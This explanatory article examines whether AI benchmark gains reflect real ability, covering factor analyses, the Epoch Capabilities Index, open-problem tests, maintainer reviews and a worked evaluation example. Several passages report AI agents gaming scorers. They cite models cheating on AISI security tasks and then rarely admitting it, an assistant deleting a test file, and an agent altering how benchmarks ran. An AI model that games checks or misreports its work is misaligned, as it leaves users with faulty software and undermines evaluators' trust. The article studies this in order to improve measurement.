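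METR judged from Sol's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again would be a direct solution.

### Whether finding a loophole shows ability

Getting round a scorer can take skill. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Finding a published fix can also be useful in real work. If a company's bug is in a public library and someone has already repaired it, a good engineer would look for that repair. But the gain doesn't transfer to bugs in private code, which nobody has fixed yet, and a benchmark score for "solving bugs" usually implies that the agent can handle those.

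Crashing a server shows some ability to cause damage, but not the ability to exploit the weakness named in the task. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is should record both the crash and whether the model exploited that weakness. Marking every cheat as a failure is cautious for someone buying a programming tool, but not for a safety evaluator, because it can make a capable model look weak.

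An agent that cheats on a benchmark may also serve its users worse. If it writes code to suit the tests, the user gets software that fails on other inputs and may not find out in time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on security tasks with explicit rules, and all five attempted to cheat. The Decoder reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to The Next Web, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them afterwards whether they had cheated.

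This evidence comes from tests, and instructions had a large effect in *ImpossibleBench*, which suggests that rates of gaming in ordinary use could be quite different. Zhong and colleagues mention a programmer whose assistant deleted a test file instead of fixing the bug, but one complaint can't show how often that happens.

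## Benchmark gains compared with other tests and real work

A real gain in ability should also appear on other tests of the same ability and in people's work.

Studies that compare benchmark results with real work can compare levels or gains. Suppose a model fixes 60% of a benchmark's bugs, but a company can use only 30% of its fixes. This comparison of levels suggests that the score predicts usefulness poorly, but we need the previous model's results to tell whether the latest gain was real. If the previous model scored 40% and the company could use 20% of its fixes, the 20-point gain on the benchmark came with a 10-point gain in usable fixes. If the company could already use 30%, the benchmark gain came with no increase in usable fixes. Most studies compare levels, so they don't directly show whether a gain was real.

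### One factor behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If scores depended mostly on how developers had prepared for each test, we would expect much weaker correlations.

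Researchers summarise these correlations with factor analysis, which psychologists use to study human abilities. In its simplest form,

score of model i on benchmark k = λₖ × gᵢ + eᵢₖ

where g is a single general ability and λ, the loading, is the strength of a benchmark's link to it. The remainder, e, covers everything specific to one benchmark, including luck and leaked answers. If all scores have a variance of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, close to Epoch AI's median. The analyst works backwards and looks for the loadings that best reproduce the whole table of correlations. In the opposite model, which *AI Cartography* (2026) calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, every benchmark measures a separate ability and all the correlations are zero.

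Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard whose operator tests every model with the same harness. Ninety-six configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The largest factor, or shared pattern in the scores, accounted for 79% of the variance, equivalent to 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks. The second accounted for the equivalent of 0.91 benchmarks, which random data could easily match, so Zhu kept only the first. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, with 75% of the variance, but it used data from the same leaderboard, so it isn't independent confirmation.

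Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work or tool use, including GDPval, a set of professional tasks. Zhu predicted scores on each of these four from the plain average of the other eleven benchmarks. Among models that Zhu had kept out of the fitting, the average explained 77% of the variation in scores. The test was a little easy, because the eleven always included the other three benchmarks of this kind.

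Zhu's study compares scores on one date and doesn't track gains over time. But newer models scored higher on the general factor, and release date explained about half of its variation, so scores on academic tests and simulated work tasks have probably risen together.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. By June 2026 Epoch AI was combining 41 benchmarks in it. The formula comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who took different exams:

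expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A much larger gain on one benchmark than on another is not necessarily a sign of inflation, because the benchmarks may have different slopes. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should therefore go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

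An evaluator can use the same formula to look for gains specific to one test. Suppose a new model's other scores still place it at 140, but its ARC-AGI score has risen from 25% to 72%. Improvement in general ability can't explain those 47 points. The cause could be a leak, targeted training, or real skill at that kind of puzzle.

The index is less suitable for measuring how much a model has improved overall. The forum post *General capability* objects that the scale's intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as those of IQ do, so ten points at one end may not be the same amount of improvement as ten points at the other. Putting people on the scale is harder still because, as *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out, some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so a single scale of difficulty doesn't fit both.

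### Training for every test at once

When scores on many benchmarks rise together, that is good evidence that the gains didn't each come from something specific to one test. It is much weaker evidence that the gains are real, because developers can prepare for many tests at once. For example, if greater ability added 2 points to each of 20 benchmark scores with every release, and targeted training added another 5, all 20 scores would rise by 7 points together and correlate almost perfectly. Only two-sevenths of that gain would be real, but a factor analysis would attribute the rest to general ability too.

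Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes this problem as a choice between two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Gains in the contingent world can still be real on the tasks that developers worked on, but they wouldn't extend to other tasks.

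The essay finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a second pattern in the scores, though this pattern is much weaker than the first and barely distinguishable from noise. Claude models did well on agent tasks but less well on vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's known focus on programming agents. If improving one ability improved all of them, that focus should have made the models exceptional at mathematics too.

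Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that the general factor reflects more than some developers practising for more tests than others. If uneven practice had produced the factor, giving every model the same practice should have weakened it, but it became stronger. Their models were fairly small, so the result may not hold for frontier models with far more specialised training.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, offers another explanation, that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Across 4,395 models and 19 reasoning and language tasks, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it (R² of 0.47). When he controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

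His results only partly support that conclusion. The dominant factor also split into three smaller ones when he rescaled the scores to allow for floors and ceilings, without including size. A correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. In any case, a gain that comes from making a model bigger can be real. Size matters for the dispute about gaming mainly because larger models also memorize more of any test questions they have seen.

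A case from ordinary software shows how easily someone can now game a broad set of tests. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes leaving an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol for a month to build a fast text-searching program. He told it not to overfit but barely supervised it. The program seemed to be 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival on a fairly comprehensive benchmark suite. On a second suite that the agent hadn't worked on, the program was about 10 times slower than the rival, and some searches took too long to finish. After Luu told the agent that he would also judge it on hidden tests, that gap shrank to about 2.4 times.

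Luu then found that the agent had also changed how the original benchmarks ran. With that corrected, the program was 1.5 times slower than the rival even on the first suite. Luu warns that his numbers are rough, but the errors he found are large. On the hidden tests, the program went from 10 times slower than the rival to 2.4 times slower, which was a real gain, although it never caught up.

### Problems that nobody had solved

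A model can't pass a test of unsolved problems by recalling the answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced 68 conjectures that were all open that August. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed most of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he thought most interesting and difficult.

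A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no internet access. Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Astra can't have memorised those two solutions, because nobody had found them. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that success on open problems directly measures whether AI can advance a field of research, which is what we ultimately want to know. They caution that a solution may still be a new arrangement of known techniques, and that experts can take a long time to judge how original it is.

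The drop from 97.6% to 3% doesn't mean that the Tier 4 score was inflated. The Tier 4 problems have known solutions, while many mathematicians had already tried and failed to solve the problems in the other set. Writing a proof in Lean can also be far harder than finding it. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the original could cite.

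Astra solved three more of the problems in further attempts, some with larger budgets and different set-ups, but Epoch AI doesn't count those solutions towards its score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI. The 3% therefore measures what one model could do alone, in Lean, for $300 a problem.

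The set is mainly useful for comparing levels of performance, not gains. Astra beat its predecessor, Sol, and probably not by luck, since it solved the same two problems in all ten of its attempts at them. But Sol scored zero, which doesn't show how close it came to solving any problems, so we can't measure the improvement or compare it with the gain on Tier 4.

Even so, a fixed list is better evidence than a series of announced breakthroughs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI admitted trying other major problems without success but didn't disclose how many. Ten solutions from 12 attempts would imply much greater ability than ten from 1,000. As solutions to the Erdős set enter training data, evaluators can drop the solved problems and compare later models on the rest.

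### Code that maintainers would accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) makes the most direct comparison of a benchmark with usable work. It uses SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for 95 bugs in three projects. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

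Maintainers can be inconsistent, so the researchers also had them review 47 original human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. The researchers divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

The pass rate was 24.2 points higher on average under the benchmark's scorer than under the maintainers' review (standard error 2.7). Maintainers usually rejected code because its quality was poor, it broke other code or it didn't fix the bug. The benchmark was meant to test for all of these except code quality.

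METR also compared gains, which few other studies do. The approval rate rose more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 percentage points a year. METR gives the corresponding difference before the division by 0.68 as 15.5 points, and together the two figures imply that

benchmark score: about 28.0 points a year

adjusted approval rate: about 18.4 points a year

transfer = 18.4/28.0, or about 0.66

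About two-thirds of the gain on the benchmark therefore also appeared in the maintainers' decisions. This estimate is very uncertain because the difference of 9.6 points has a standard error of 5.5. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to 1. Among models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, approvals rose faster than benchmark scores. METR calls the evidence on gains weak.

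The missing third may have causes other than gaming. The models had one attempt each and couldn't revise their code after a review, as a human programmer would. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining quality problems. The study's main analysis also assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the automatic tests, although audits have found that some of those tests reject correct work. METR checked 27 bugs for this problem and found one case.

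Some real progress also didn't show up in the approval rate. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, approvals barely rose, but many fixes that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. A maintainer could probably tidy up such a fix faster than write a new one. All five models are old, so the ratio may be different for current ones.

### Research and professional tasks

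Software tests at least specify what a program should do, whereas open-ended research involves deciding what would count as a good answer. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

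This comparison covers only two cases and measures the level of performance rather than improvement, so it doesn't conflict with large gains on programming benchmarks. Earlier models might have failed at the engineering as well. If so, the agents had improved at part of the job without yet producing research that the authors would accept. A study that records only acceptance or rejection will miss this progress.

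GDPval has the opposite limitation. The leaderboard that Zhu used reports GDPval results as Elo ratings, which, as in chess, measure performance relative to competitors. One model can rate higher than another even if a client would find neither model's work good enough to use. METR suspects that its warning against reading too much into benchmark scores also applies to this version of GDPval. Zhu acknowledges that predicting one column of a leaderboard from the others doesn't show whether any of them predicts performance in real professional work.

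In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to measure how far AI can automate remote work. A single model's result on such an index is again a level of performance, not a gain. To find out whether a gain on another benchmark carried over, an evaluator would have to run the old and new models on the same paid work and compare the improvement there with the benchmark gain.

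### More code but fewer extra releases

Field studies measure what happens when people use AI in their jobs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads. These results don't by themselves show that most of the improvement in AI programming isn't real.

That doesn't follow, because writing code is only part of producing software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and approve the release. Suppose writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which is an increase of 180%. The other 64% takes as long as before, so

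new time per release = 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the old time

A team could then make about 30% more releases (1/0.77 ≈ 1.3). In this example, the code is as good as before, and the gap comes entirely from the rest of the process. If reviewers were already overworked, releases might not increase at all until the company hired more reviewers or changed how they worked.

The same figures would also fit if AI produced large amounts of code that reviewers sent back, because activity would then rise much faster than releases. METR's merge study suggests that this happens to some extent. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could check how often reviewers reject AI-written changes, how long finished code waits for approval, and how much of it programmers later undo.

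We also can't treat 30/180 as a transfer ratio, because the 180% is a maximum and measures the amount of coding, not a benchmark score. Downloads are an even less direct measure, because they also depend on demand for new programs.

Field results can still correct a careless reading of benchmarks. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers working on open-source projects were slower when they used AI, at a time when the best models could fix 40–52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. This comparison involved older models and looked at levels of performance, not gains. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured the change in output that came with using AI, not the change from switching to a better model. A direct test of a benchmark gain would give some teams the new model and let others keep the old one, then compare how much working software each group released.

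## Judging a reported gain: a worked example

Few evaluators can give a new model to half of a company's employees and compare their results with the other half's. They usually have to combine kinds of evidence that are easier to gather. The order of the checks matters because a mistake in an early one can make later ones unreliable.

In an invented case, a developer announces that its new model scores 18 points higher than its old one on a public test of 500 bookkeeping questions. An accountancy firm that uses the old model to answer questions from small businesses asks an evaluator whether to switch.

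### The order of checks

The evaluator first writes down the claim that the new model will answer more of the firm's queries correctly. She also records how big a gain would justify switching, say five points. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide for independent evaluators, treats it as best practice to agree on the objectives and method before collecting data.

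She then runs both models with the same harness and scorer. The developer had given the new model a longer reply limit. With equal limits, the scores are 60% and 75%, so the gain is 15 points, not 18. The guide says that scoring should always be the same, but prompts can differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. Anyone who adjusts prompts should do it on questions that aren't used for the final result. The guide suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result. This split is a drawback on a small test, since keeping only 125 of 500 questions for the final result doubles the margin of error.

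Next she checks for exposure. If the developer has published the training data, she searches it; otherwise she examines the model's output. Suppose she gets the new model to recite 30 of the public questions with their answers. The old model got 18 of those right, so memorizing them added at most 12 marks, or 2.4 points. Leaks she didn't find, or practice on similar questions, could have added more.

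Next, people write 500 new questions following the original instructions and match them in difficulty to the original questions. On this fresh test, the old model scores 58% and the new one scores 66%.

She adds a related test, in which the models look for mistakes in a set of accounts, to see whether the gain extends beyond that style of question. The old model scores well above chance on this test but has room to improve.

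She also reads a sample of the replies, because a model may reach the right figure by faulty reasoning, or the scorer may reject a correct answer because of its format. The guide recommends keeping full logs and examining failures and odd results especially closely. Evaluators can use a language model to scan logs for cheating, but they should check its judgements against human reviewers'.

Finally, both models answer some of the firm's past queries, and an accountant marks the replies without knowing which model wrote them. This check tests the claim most directly and comes last only because it is slow and expensive. If the firm could afford to mark thousands of replies, it could skip most of the other checks.

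### How much of the gain carried over

These are the results of the two 500-question tests, in per cent and percentage points:

| Test | Old model | New model | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 60 | 75 | 15 | 9 to 21 |
| Fresh | 58 | 66 | 8 | 2 to 14 |
| Difference between the gains | – | – | 7 | −1 to 15 |

About 8 of the 15 points carried over, a transfer ratio of 0.53. The intervals use the formula that Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for models whose results are independent:

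standard error of a gain = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of questions. For the fresh test this is 3.06 points, and the interval extends 1.96 times that far on either side of 8. The difference between the gains combines the errors of both tests, so its standard error is √(2.92² + 3.06²), or 4.23 points.

The new model is therefore very probably better at fresh questions. The results suggest that the public gain is inflated, but they don't establish it, because the interval for the 7-point difference includes zero. The transfer ratio could be anywhere from about 0.13 to just over 1. With only two models, the evaluator can't fit the regression line that researchers use to estimate carry-over across many models.

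If the scores stayed the same, about 700 questions per test would make the interval exclude zero. But even if the true difference is exactly 7 points, a new pair of 700-question tests would show a smaller difference about half the time, and the interval would then include zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, she needs about 1,430 questions per test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a real example, in which two models differed by 0.46 points on a 10,042-question benchmark. The difference was just statistically significant by one standard test, but the benchmark had only about half the questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting it.

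People often check instead whether the two scores' own intervals overlap, which can mislead. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, says that with overlapping intervals there may be no statistical reason to think one model is better. Here the intervals for the fresh scores, 53.7–62.3% and 61.8–70.2%, overlap slightly, yet the interval for the gain excludes zero.

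### Comparing answers question by question

So far the calculation has treated the runs as independent, as if each model had answered its own set of 500 questions. In fact both answered the same ones, so a hard question lowers both scores and mostly cancels out of the comparison. Suppose the fresh results break down like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 250 | 40 |
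| Old model wrong | 80 | 130 |

The models differ on only 120 questions, and the new one wins 80 of those. The gain is still (80 − 40)/500, or 8 points, but now

standard error = √((120/500 − 0.08²)/500) = 2.2 points

so the interval narrows from 2–14 to about 4–12. In this table the correlation between the two models' marks is 0.5. If it is also 0.5 on the public test, the interval for the 7-point difference becomes about 1 to 13. The evaluator can now conclude that the public gain is at least slightly inflated, without asking a single extra question.

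A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, which implies a correlation slightly above 0.5. In the example, pairing cuts the requirement from 1,430 questions per test to about 720. (Miller's own illustration says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.)

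Pairing doesn't remove every source of error. A model tends to get questions that share a passage or a set of accounts right or wrong together, so 500 of them carry less information than 500 unrelated ones. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. A model may also answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. Asking each question several times reduces only the noise in the answers. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the total variance, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

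### Four verdicts

Different findings would change the verdict on the same 15-point public gain. In the first three rows below, each test has about 1,000 questions, compared in pairs, so each gain is accurate to about three points. The last row uses 500 fresh questions, 250 related ones and 100 of the firm's queries.

| Fresh test | Related test | Firm's queries | What the replies show | Verdict |
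| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +14 | +11 | +10 | Sound reasoning | Broad gain |
| +13 | +1 | +11 | Sound reasoning on familiar kinds of question | Narrow but useful gain |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | Recited answers on the public test | Hollow gain |
| +8 (4 to 12) | +3 (−3 to 9) | +5 (−5 to 15) | Nothing unusual | Undetermined |

In the second row, the developer probably trained the model heavily on this type of question. The firm still benefits because its clients ask the same type of question, but the developer could not fairly advertise the model as better at accountancy in general.

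A hollow gain means that the new model is about as good as the old one, not that it is bad. The evaluator can call the gain hollow because her tests were precise enough to rule out the five-point gain the firm needs. If a small test had shown a gain of 1 point with a margin of error of 10 points, the right verdict would have been "undetermined".

In the last row, the new model is better at fresh questions, but the results don't show whether it is at least five points better at the firm's work. The claim is about the firm's queries, so marking more of those would help most. The firm would need to mark about 1,000 to measure the gain to within three points.

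### What a mistake would cost

An undetermined gain can still justify a decision. Suppose the firm handles 10,000 queries a year, each extra correct reply saves it £5, and the new model costs £2,500 a year more. Each percentage point of improvement is then worth £500 a year, which gives the five-point threshold. If the firm can cancel at any time, a month's trial costs about £200 extra and provides evidence from real work. The firm should be more careful if a wrong reply could lead to a tax penalty for a client, because many more correct answers to easy questions might not make up for a few serious mistakes. The International Network's guide gives a similar example of a hiring tool, where one employer may care most about not missing strong candidates and another about filtering out weak ones.

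A researcher who wants to credit a new training method with the gain needs stronger evidence than the firm does, because the claim covers more than one model. *PolyRoute* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for directing users' requests in twelve languages, advises anyone claiming a gain of a few points to repeat the training with several random seeds. Suppose a model's true score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one training run per method, the interval for the 8-point fresh gain widens to about −1 to 17 points. With five runs per method, it is about 2 to 14. The researcher should also prepare both sets of models for the test in the same way.

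For an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, missing a real ability is usually the worse mistake. Suppose the 500 questions were about breaking into computer systems, and the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could answer 70% of them. The new model scores 66% on the fresh test, but the interval reaches 70% and the public score is 75%. Recalled facts can help an attacker too, so she shouldn't subtract the apparent inflation. She should treat the model as having crossed the threshold until better evidence rules it out. The guide suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk, rather than average accuracy, which would suit a question about typical use. However, this caution can lead to unnecessary safeguards, which can delay a release and block legitimate users.

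### Practices that make gains easier to judge

Keeping a test private stops developers from training on its questions, even by accident. NIST (2026) acts as a neutral third party in its blind-testing programme and promises to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme launched in July 2026 with three tests and results for one model. PYMNTS reports that NIST warned against assuming these early results predict performance in all real-world uses.

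ISED proposes that benchmark makers withhold part of every test and compare scores on the published and withheld parts. It suggests that they would have to withhold a large share, because developers can use the published questions to generate more training material. Even then, the comparison can fail to detect training on the same style of question, as the MuSR experiment showed.

The main drawback of a private test is that everyone has to trust whoever holds it. Outsiders can't check the answer key, and audits of public benchmarks have repeatedly found faulty items. The holder might depend on a developer for money, or choose topics that suit one company's models. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the developer the questions to test it.

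Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, recommend hiding the questions in use but publishing the procedures, including who wrote the questions and how the benchmark's holder checks for contamination. In their mathematical model, publishing questions lowers a benchmark's validity and publishing procedures raises it. Both results follow directly from the model's assumptions, which leave out the benefit of readers finding errors in published questions. A holder could get some of that benefit by releasing questions after retiring them.

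Regularly adding dated questions requires less trust, because outsiders can inspect each batch after its first use. But replacing questions is expensive. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost rises as models improve, because only very hard questions still separate the best models, and few people can write them. On one platform for expert work, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This shows that hard tasks cost more, but not how fast benchmark costs will rise.

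Automation may reduce the work of writing new tasks. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that produced 120 new business tasks in under two days. GPT-5.5 both wrote and reviewed the tasks, so the reviewing agents may miss the same problems as the writing agents. The researchers also released the system, so a developer could use it to generate practice tasks in the same style. The system adjusts difficulty until a test agent scores roughly 40–60%, so scores from different batches may not be comparable. An evaluator would have to run the old and new models on the same batch.

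Developers can also disclose their checks for test material in the training data. According to Ganhotra, Anthropic's launch notes for Claude Opus 4.7 said that its memorisation screens had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. A more useful disclosure would describe the screen and give both the number of flagged problems and the score without them. But a developer that checks carefully and reports what it finds can seem less trustworthy than one that never checked. Outsiders also can't verify the result without access to the training data, which developers may want to keep secret for commercial or legal reasons.

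An audit trail records how someone produced a score, including the model version, settings, scoring code and full logs. Maintaining it takes experts' time, and publishing all of it could reveal private questions or methods of attack. ISED therefore suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the model's developer. It also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported a rise from 68.5% to 73.1% on one of its internal programming benchmarks without disclosing what was in it, so outsiders can't judge that gain.

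Some useful disclosures take almost no effort. *PolyRoute* reports the smallest difference its 322-item test can reliably detect. For its top five fine-tuned systems, that difference is 3.6 points, which is larger than any gap between them, so readers can see that the test doesn't reliably rank them. Miller asks developers to publish the difference between two models with its paired standard error and the correlation between their scores. A developer could also publish a list of which numbered questions each model got right, without revealing the questions. Anyone could then do the paired comparison, even on a private test.
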